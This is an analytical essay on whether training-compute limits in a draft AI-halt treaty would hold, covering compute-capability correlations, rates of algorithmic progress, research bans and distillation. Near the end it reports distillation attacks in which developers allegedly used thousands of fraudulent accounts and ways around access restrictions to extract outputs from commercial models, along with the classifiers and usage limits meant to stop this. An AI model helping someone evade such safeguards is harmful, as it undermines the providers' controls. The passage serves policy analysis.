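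Forecasters can also predict a model's ability from its release date instead of its compute. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six forecasting methods, including some that predict benchmark scores directly from compute or release date. The two are hard to separate, because newer models have better algorithms and post-training as well as larger training runs. A high correlation between compute and ability over several years therefore partly reflects progress that would have happened without extra compute.

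Some of the scatter comes from the tests rather than the models. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied how multiple-choice tests turn a model's probabilities into scores. The log probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with compute. Partway through the conversion to scores, only 40% of the questions in one benchmark still had a correlation above 0.75, and a further step weakened the correlation again. Compute can therefore track what a model has learned more closely than it tracks the model's test scores.

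Other correlations look stronger than they should because they cover models trained with very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI warns in its comparison of benchmarks that the range of models affects the result. Suppose that R² is 0.9 among models whose compute is spread evenly over six orders of magnitude. With the same slope and scatter, R² would be only 0.2 among models within a single order of magnitude. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP is probably more able than one trained with 10^20, but compute is a much poorer guide to the difference between 8 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which inspectors would have to care about.

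### The best that a given amount of compute can do

For a ban, the average model matters less than the best one that somebody could train below the limit. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated something close to that best model's performance. Using results for thousands of open-weight models on six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only 2% of models would exceed at each amount of pretraining compute. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 56% on MMLU-Pro, 42% on GPQA and 54% on the hardest MATH problems. The compute figures exclude post-training.

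Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the boundary stayed in place. They fitted it to one batch of releases and tested it on the next, using four batches running up to March 2025. The share of later models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98% on four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Models released up to March 2026 also mostly stayed below it. The boundary kept rising on mathematics, mainly among models trained with a lot of compute.

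This supports a fixed limit more strongly than most of the other evidence does, at least for tests that depend on broad knowledge. But compute contributes less to the boundary's accuracy than it seems to. Across all six benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary missed the 98% target by 2.2 percentage points on average, while a flat boundary that ignored compute missed it by only 3.6. The boundary is also designed so that 2% of models exceed it, and a single exceptional model could defeat a ban.

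### Small models that beat large ones

The best-known case against relying on the correlation comes from the computer scientist Sara Hooker. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters had improved rapidly on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, and more and more large models scored below the best small one. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of its parameters. Hooker credits better data and training methods. She also objects that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over another number.

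These comparisons use parameter counts, but a compute limit restricts the number of operations. Falcon 180B trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the formula 6 × N × D, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama 7.2 × 10^23, so Falcon is 22 times larger but used only about five times as much compute. Llama 3 8B also took more compute than BLOOM 176B, which trained on about 370 billion tokens and used roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama outperformed Falcon despite using less compute, which is an exception to the rule that more compute gives better results, but a much smaller one than the models' sizes suggest. The MIRI limit would permit Llama, the better model, but not Falcon.

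Hooker repeats the argument, with the same pairs of models, in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. Zhang and colleagues re-examined it on newer leaderboard data and found that how well it holds depends on the task. Over the period their data covers, the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge. Small models had nearly caught up with large ones in mathematics, but large models kept a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro. Parameter count is again an imperfect stand-in for compute, because training a 13-billion-parameter model takes 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP on 2 trillion tokens and 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP on 36 trillion.

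Hooker accepts that scale can increase risk. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private information, but these problems appear far below 10^25 FLOP. She recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, used alongside an index of several risk measures. Such a threshold could, for instance, cover the top few percent of each year's models by compute. That would suit a regulator who wants to examine the leading models, but it would undermine a ban. If developers kept enlarging their training runs, the threshold would rise too, while better algorithms made each permitted operation more productive.

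### Stronger models from smaller runs

GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4.5, provide a clearer counterexample because both are OpenAI flagship models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has not published the figures. Yet Ho and colleagues score GPT-5 at 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09. At the average Llama slope, a developer would need about 28 times as much training compute to gain that 0.56 through compute alone.

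Epoch AI attributes the improvement to reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Developers had typically spent a hundred times more on pretraining than on post-training. The new methods let them cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training achieve what previously took $200 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training. At the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assume for an H100, $2 million pays for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly thirty times the post-training limit in the MIRI draft. The draft would therefore have prohibited using these methods at that scale, though not necessarily a cheaper version of them.

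GPT-5 was not an isolated case. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. OpenAI's o3 was one of them, and it scores 2.51 against GPT-4's 1.60. At the average Llama slope, the extra compute accounts for at most 0.18 of the 0.91-point difference. The rest came from better methods and data, and from the computation o3 uses for each answer. Over roughly the same period, some very large training runs gave disappointing results. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating the best competing models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Claude model.

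This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Mertens and colleagues that compute explains most of frontier performance. Their data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new, and they calculate compute from parameters and tokens, which leaves out most of the compute used in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports that the leading ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. (The published index uses larger numbers than the scale above.) Compute may therefore be a poor guide to the performance of frontier models since 2024, though it was a good guide until then.

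Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary. It said developers were expanding post-training so much faster than pretraining that post-training would take up a large share of the budget within little more than a year. After that, further progress would again require larger runs, and GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

A disclosure by Anthropic on 4 December 2026 suggests that smaller runs remained competitive for longer than that. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". He added that some used considerably less and that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He concluded that compute tracks frontier progress less accurately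 than people assume. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, and Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June. AI companies usually keep such figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this one would help competitors.

The total apparently includes reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish clarified this on Twitter. If so, Anthropic didn't keep its models under 10^26 merely by moving computation from pretraining to a stage it left out of the count. backslashN calls the news really bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because small, unmonitored clusters may become dangerous sooner than the agreements' designers assumed.

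Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that "most" allows exceptions. He thinks the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He supposes that the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. These are an outsider's guesses, but if they are right, Anthropic's most capable models also took the most compute to train, as in the Llama families.

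The disclosure also matters less for the MIRI limit than for California's threshold. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, would still exceed the MIRI limit tenfold. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about four months to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than three years to perform 10^26. McCandlish gave only an upper bound, so nobody outside Anthropic can say whether a frontier model now requires closer to 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

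### Ranking models and fixing a limit

Compute is a fairly good way to rank models of the same period if the differences in compute are large. The spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues measured allows a rough estimate, assuming that efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If one developer released two models at about the same time, the one with three times the compute would score higher on MMLU-Pro about 70% of the time. With ten times the compute, it would score higher about 87% of the time, and with a hundred times, about 99%. Compute ranks models from different developers less reliably, because an efficient developer can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

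Those odds are good enough for choosing a dozen models to test. A ban needs a training compute threshold below which no developer can reach a given level of ability for as long as the treaty lasts. The evidence for such a threshold is strongest on tests of broad knowledge, where it barely moved in nearly two years of open-weight releases. The evidence is weakest in mathematics and for reasoning models, where ability improved greatly with little or no increase in training compute.

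Ho and colleagues estimate that the general ability of models trained with the same amount of compute rises by about 0.3 a year on their scale, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.3 a year, the best model allowed under a fixed compute limit would improve in about two years by as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5.

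## How quickly do better algorithms erode a fixed limit?

On Ho and colleagues' scale, ability rises by about 0.168 each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). A gain of 0.3 a year at constant compute therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.3/0.168), or roughly six, so a developer can reach last year's ability with about a sixth of last year's FLOP. Researchers call this yearly fall in the compute needed "algorithmic progress", although it also includes gains from better data.

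Other estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability range from 3× to 60×, according to Barnett. If a dangerous ability now needs 100 times as much compute as the limit, it would come within the limit in about four years at the lowest rate and a little over one year at the highest.

### Catching up and moving ahead

The estimates measure two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a level of ability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms would bring to the best models if compute stayed the same.

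Catch-up progress is easier to observe than frontier progress, because a researcher only needs an older model and a newer one that reached the same score with less training compute. To measure frontier progress, a researcher has to estimate what old methods would have achieved with far more compute than was ever used on them, usually by extrapolating from small runs.

Catching up is probably faster than advancing the frontier because followers know that the goal is achievable, may learn how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. If a treaty prevents anyone from building superintelligence, there will be no leader to learn from, so the highest catch-up rates probably overstate how fast the compute needed to build it would fall. Those rates apply more directly to abilities that existing models already have.

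### A formula fitted to eleven years of models

The figure of 3× a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023, with each model's size, training data and loss on standard collections of text. They then added time to DeepMind's scaling law:

L = E + A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

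Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which better methods raise the effective value of each parameter and each token. If a is 0.5, a model built a year later performs as though it had 65% more parameters. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so "effective compute" grows at the rate a + b. If effective parameters and effective data each double every 16 months, effective compute doubles every eight months.

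The study estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved roughly every eight months, which is a fall of about 2.8× a year. The interval for the halving time ran from 2 to 22 months, or from 64× down to 1.5× a year. The study covers only pretraining, so it excludes the gains developers have since made from reinforcement learning.

It also assumes that every developer in a given year had equally good methods. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls this assumption clearly false. He reports an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate may be as much as nine times lower.

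### Lines through the cheapest models

The figure of 60× comes from Aaron Scher, the first author of the treaty draft, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). His method is simpler:

1. Take each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and an estimate of its training compute.
2. Choose a score, such as 30, and list the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had used.
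3. Plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fit a straight line. Its slope is the yearly fall.
4. Repeat for other scores and combine the slopes.

Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and obtained twelve slopes, ranging from 2× to about 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×. He also took a weighted average on a logarithmic scale, choosing the weights by judgement, and got 57×, which he rounds to 60×. Leaving out the steepest slope while keeping the same weights lowers that average to about 25×.

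Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate how such a rate erodes a fixed limit. Scher estimates that Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, far above the MIRI limit. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months later and took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, below the limit. It scored higher on the same tests, but it wrote about seven times as many tokens to answer them.

### Are the high figures too high?

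Readers of Scher's post objected that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data over time. Either would make newer models look more efficient than they are. Scher accepted both as important limitations.

Scher conceded less on reasoning models. A critic argued that they replace training compute with inference compute, so a comparison based on training compute alone makes them look more efficient than they are. Scher replied that learning to reason is algorithmic progress, just like the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He also thinks inference is usually too cheap to matter for catastrophic risk, and cites a study in which models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. His point about cost is fair for hazards that require only a few long answers, but weaker for those that require thousands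 of models working for months. The critic's point changes little for a limit on training compute, though, because the limit does not count inference.

The data are also thin. Each line rests on two to eight models, and because the method picks the model that used the least compute at each capability level, one mistaken compute estimate can determine the trend. An early version gave 200× a year because of such mistakes. The 30,000× line starts with Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched its level about a week later with what was estimated to be a fraction of the compute. A week is too short for new algorithmic discoveries to explain that difference. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which the critic had singled out, and still got a median of 16× and an average of 44×.

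Scher's own forecast for the following year is 20×, lower than his headline figure, with an 80% chance that the value lies between 2× and 200×. He and the critic also predicted how much the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model's score would fall in a year. Scher predicted 20× and the critic about 13×. The critic added that such scores overstate real progress, but both agreed that 3× was too low an estimate for catch-up.

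Price data show smaller gains. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3. These figures measure the efficiency of running finished models, not training them, so they are only indirect evidence of how quickly a training limit erodes.

### How much is better data?

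Epoch AI's review estimates the rate of algorithmic progress at about 10× a year, counting post-training, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Ho describes the evidence as shoddy and says his guess might change from one day to the next. But he trusts the broad conclusion that the rate is several times a year, partly because different methods lead to it. A simple comparison also supports it. gpt-oss-20b was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 and does much better on a test of academic knowledge, which works out to 2× to 5× a year.

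Ho doubts that new algorithms explain most of this gain in efficiency. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not very different. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data, including text that stronger models wrote.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, goes further and estimates that, apart from the Transformer, better learning algorithms have saved less than 10× in total since 2018, or about 30% a year. It checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and took $73 of computing to train, where OpenAI paid about $43,000. The essay suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from running the hardware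 better and 8× from data. Only the algorithms and the data clearly reduce the FLOP count, and together they would reduce it 40× in seven years, or 1.7× a year.

The breakdown is a guess by an author who claims no expertise in training models. But if it is roughly right, treaty drafters have to worry about data at least as much as algorithms.

### How long a limit lasts

Suppose that training a model with a given ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and that this requirement falls by a factor of r each year. The requirement reaches the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP after 2 / log₁₀(r) years, and 10^22 FLOP, the level at which oversight ends, after twice as long.

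| Yearly fall | Basis | Years until 10^24 | Years until 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Loss of models from 2012–2023 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues' ability scale | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 16× | Scher's median | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 20× | Scher's forecast | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 60× | Scher's weighted average | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Epoch AI's range of 2× to 50× a year corresponds to 6.6 years at the slow end and 1.2 years at the fast end. Widening the gap between the requirement and the limit by another factor of ten adds only about two years at 3× a year and nine months at 20×.

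These calculations assume a constant rate of progress, which cannot hold for long. Even 3× a year would compound to a 3.5-billion-fold gain over twenty years, and training a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would then take less than a second on one H100. But the drafters expect the halt to last for decades, and nobody knows at what point progress will slow.

### Lowering the limit

If the compute requirement falls, the treaty can lower the limit to match. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would have its parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold. If algorithms improved 20× a year, the requirement could fall from 10^25 FLOP to 5 × 10^23, half the MIRI limit, between annual meetings. The MIRI draft is better suited to such a rate because it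 includes an emergency power to change limits immediately.

If better methods make training ten times as efficient, a compute limit can fall to a tenth of its original level and still permit models as capable as before. This works only if efficiency improves evenly across abilities and types of model. Small models have improved much faster in mathematics than in broad knowledge, so a limit that fell fast enough to hold mathematical ability constant would make the permitted models steadily worse at recalling facts. It would also restrict narrow scientific models that had not become more efficient.

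The officials would also have to know how quickly algorithms improve. If they lowered the limit by 3× a year while the true rate of improvement was 20×, the limit would be almost seven times too high after a year.

If the limit is lowered to keep pace with better algorithms, it eventually covers hardware that inspectors cannot monitor. Scher and colleagues point out that the cluster size that needs monitoring shrinks as fast as the compute requirement. If algorithms improve 3× a year, then after about two and a half years one H100 could do what now takes 16, the largest cluster their draft leaves unmonitored. At 20× a year, this would take eleven months. Cheaper chips add to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain in operations per dollar at about 1.3× a year, on top of algorithmic progress. Scheduled reductions in the limit can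 prolong a halt by a few years, but they cannot sustain one for decades unless something also slows algorithmic research.

### Do gains at large scale reach small runs?

A limit on compute might itself slow algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested where past gains came from by removing modern components from a small Transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most components saved less than 2×. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, saved 7.9×, less than the 21.7× obtained by multiplying the separate savings.

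The researchers then trained both designs at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10^16. They extrapolated these curves to the scale of 2023 and found a total gain of 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the Transformer and from DeepMind's discovery that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text. At small scale, the same decade of innovation produced a gain of less than 100×.

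According to the research described in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, algorithmic efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it did, but would have improved only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At that fixed scale, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, so a hundredfold gain takes about seven years instead of under four. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would hold better than the MIRI draft treaty assumes, which reduces the need to ban research. It is more pessimistic about plans that hold back algorithms but let training runs keep growing, because larger runs make the best ideas easier to spot.

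This is the most encouraging evidence for a fixed limit, but it supports a limit of 10^18 FLOP better than one of 10^24. A run just below the MIRI limit is larger than the runs of about 10^23 FLOP to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, so it already gets nearly all of the gain from both big changes. The extrapolation also spans five orders of magnitude. Their experiments leave out better data and post-training, and Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat its predecessor with a tenth of the FLOP, which scale cannot explain.

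*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) draws a similar distinction between advances that need a lot of compute and advances that help at any scale. It argues that limits on hardware would slow the first kind, while the second would keep improving models below any threshold.

### What researchers need to make a discovery

Even if a new method works in small runs, finding it might take large runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the computation used in the papers that introduced them. The experiments behind the original Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight chips, which a single H100 could repeat in a little over a day. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, which can be shown without a full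 training run.

A cap of eight H100s, or of the compute used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the 36. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, which suggests that much of the last decade's progress could have happened without monitoring.

However, these compute requirements have been growing by about 2.5× a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take around 10^24 FLOP of experiments and 1,000 H100s, and caps would start to limit this research. Barnett counted only published experiments, so the figures leave out failed attempts and later tests at full scale. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would use it sparingly and look for ideas that need less of it to test.

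Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume a much tighter link between compute and algorithmic progress. In their model, investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so when compute grows more slowly, algorithms also improve more slowly. Barnett's list suggests that this assumption is too optimistic for a treaty to rely on, and he concludes that caps need to be combined with legal restrictions on research.

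### Banning the research

Article VIII of the MIRI draft would place such restrictions on methods that greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose systems or reduce the compute they need, on training spread over unmonitored sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Medical diagnosis, robotics and other specific applications would remain unrestricted. An international office would sort restricted work into a "controlled" class, which it would monitor, and a prohibited class, which nobody could fund, teach or publish.

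Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but argue that it is unavoidable. Besides steady gains in algorithmic efficiency of 3× a year, they fear sudden jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and the next such jump could come without warning. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that no limit in FLOP would help.

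Enforcement would depend more on monitoring people than on monitoring machines. The drafters think that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the necessary skills, and they propose interviews, checks on who employs them, and protection for whistleblowers. They cite as a precedent the 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. But a bomb programme also needs uranium and large plants, which inspectors can find, while developing an algorithm may take only one workstation. The ban would probably stop open publication and most company research, since few people want to work illegally. That could slow progress a great deal, but the ban is much less likely to stop a determined government.

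### Allowing only approved methods

The draft also restricts the algorithms themselves, through a list of approved techniques. A developer who finds a better algorithm cannot use it in any run above 10^22 FLOP unless the technical body has approved it. An unfamiliar method in the submitted code would also suggest forbidden research. If the list contained only methods that predate the treaty, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP in year ten could use no better algorithm than one in year one. The restriction removes much of the commercial reason to look for improvements.

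A list of algorithms is weakest on data. It can name optimisers and network designs, but "better text" is not a technique, and the draft gives inspectors no standard for deciding when a collection of text is too good. If Ho is right that most progress comes from data, the list would hold back only the smaller part of that progress.

The list also does nothing below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody inspects the code. If an ability takes 10^24 FLOP with approved methods, secret progress of 3× a year would bring it within reach of unmonitored runs in about four years, and progress of 20× a year would do so in about 18 months. The list and the research ban therefore depend on each other, because the list covers only the runs large enough for inspectors to see and the ban has to cover the rest.

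### When AI does the research

Automated research would shorten all of these periods. If it doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, a yearly fall of 10× would become 100×, and the two years in the table would become one.

The speed-up so far is hard to measure. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the code is as good as before. *My picture of the present in AI*, another 2026 estimate, puts the gain at 1.6× for engineering speed but only 1.15× to 1.2× for overall AI progress, because engineering is one part of research and experiments must still wait for chips. At 1.2 times the speed, two years of algorithmic progress would take 20 months.

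Full automation could do far more, but Ho argues that if large gains appear only in large runs, a shortage of compute will hold back artificial researchers as it does human ones. He now thinks an explosive feedback loop is less likely than he once did, though he doesn't rule it out. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* adds that millions of virtual researchers may struggle to divide the work and recombine their results. A strict cap on training would tighten the compute constraint, but it would not stop artificial researchers from improving data or finding methods that work in small runs, which are the discoveries that threaten a limit most.

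A schedule of reductions would become less effective first, because the rate officials were measuring would already have changed. The approved list would still control which methods large runs may use, but anyone training below 10^22 FLOP could use a growing number of better ones.

The research ban would change most if AI programs did the research, because interviews and employment records would then be useless, as Barnett recognises. Inspectors would have to check what existing models are doing on the chips that run them. The MIRI draft permits running existing models because its drafters judged in August 2025 that those models did not obviously speed up the path to superintelligence.

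## Does distillation let small models inherit what large runs produced?

Small training runs are more productive partly because some of their data is text that stronger models wrote. A developer who trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs gets part of the benefit of the teacher's training run without repeating it. If students can match their teachers, a limit on training compute will allow some models that are as capable as ones it forbids.

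### Learning from probabilities and from text

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described the original method in 2015. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's whole list. The loss for one token is:

L = −Σ q(i) × ln p(i)

Here q(i) is the teacher's probability for token i, p(i) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. In ordinary pretraining, q is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others, which leaves only −ln p for that token.

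Suppose the teacher predicts the next word after "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Canberra" 80%, "Sydney" 15% and "Melbourne" 5%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The student's loss is then 0.82, and its minimum is 0.61, reached when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Ordinary training text would contain only the word "Canberra". The teacher's probabilities carry more information per token because they also show that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

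Hinton and colleagues also divided the models' raw scores by a number above 1, called the temperature, before comparing the two lists. This flattens both lists, giving unlikely tokens more weight. Developers often add the ordinary loss on the correct answer, so the student doesn't learn only from the teacher.

This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which companies rarely give to customers. The form now common needs only text:

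1. The developer collects questions, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. The teacher writes answers, preferably with its reasoning.
3. The developer discards answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. The student trains on the rest as ordinary text, one token at a time.

Distillation takes little compute because the compute-intensive work was already done in training the teacher. A model that learns to reason through reinforcement learning has to generate many failed attempts to find a few good ones, and its student then trains mostly on the good ones. But the student still needs enough pretraining to make use of them.

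### How much students gain

DeepSeek published the best-known example of distillation in January 2025, along with its reasoning model R1. It fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them solutions written by R1. DeepSeek's report gives their scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The compute figures for the six models are estimates, calculated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, with 18 trillion tokens for Qwen and 15 trillion for Llama.

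| Model | Pretraining FLOP | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| R1, the teacher | about 4 × 10^24 in total | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | unpublished | 9.3% | 49.9% |

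The 7-billion-parameter student poses a problem for a treaty because it fits under the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP, yet it solved six times as many of the competition problems as GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of 2024. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them twice, fine-tuning this student took about 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of R1's training. Including pretraining, the student took about a fifth as much compute as R1.

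DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning instead of on R1's solutions. That version scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled one. At that size, training on a stronger model's solutions worked much better than applying reinforcement learning to the small model itself.

A student model may need very few examples. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Its AIME score rose from 8 of the 30 problems to 15. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is roughly 10^19 FLOP and costs about $12 at the rental price used earlier. The examples probably taught the model to use what it already knew in longer chains of reasoning, since so few could hardly have taught it much new mathematics.

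Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that distillation and similar reuse of existing models can cut training compute by up to about tenfold. One of their examples is Orca, which was distilled from ChatGPT and GPT-4 using about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. In another experiment, the best distilled models matched models trained without distillation while using 60% less compute, only a 2.5-fold reduction. The tenfold figure is a rough upper estimate because it is partly based on the assumption that a model a tenth of the size takes a tenth of the compute to train.

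In 2026, Anthropic trained students on the output of a much stronger teacher, its own Claude Opus 4.8, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student trained on the teacher's full reasoning scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes a teacher less useful to copy, though still quite useful.

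### Copying without permission

Companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and competitors can distil those models too, through ordinary customer accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and finds that it considerably reduces the time and money they spend on a frontier model.

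The accusers are competitors of these companies and the government of a rival state, so their account of how much distillation helped the companies deserves some caution. Their figures still allow an estimate of the compute involved. Training one student with 37 billion active parameters on all 16 million exchanges, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, would take about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. That is 7% of the MIRI draft's limit for post-training, and too little to require even a report.

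Companies can make distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. These methods include restrictions on who can retrieve a model's reasoning, classifiers that block attempts to extract it, and stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It also warns that distillers will move to less protected models if other developers don't adopt similar defenses.

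Training the same student on one trillion tokens would take about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice what the MIRI draft allows for post-training, so the limit would matter to a distiller with trillions of tokens. But the refused traffic probably came from many customers, and the results with 1,000 and 800,000 examples suggest that a distiller can achieve a great deal with much less data.

### What students fail to inherit

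The smaller models distilled from R1 inherited its ability in mathematics better than its ability in science. The smallest scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, a mathematics test, but 16 percentage points lower on GPQA Diamond, a science test that requires more factual knowledge. A worked solution can show a model how to check a step or try another approach, but 800,000 solutions contain only a small part of what a large model was trained on. The difference in scores matches the split between mathematics and knowledge that Zhang and colleagues found.

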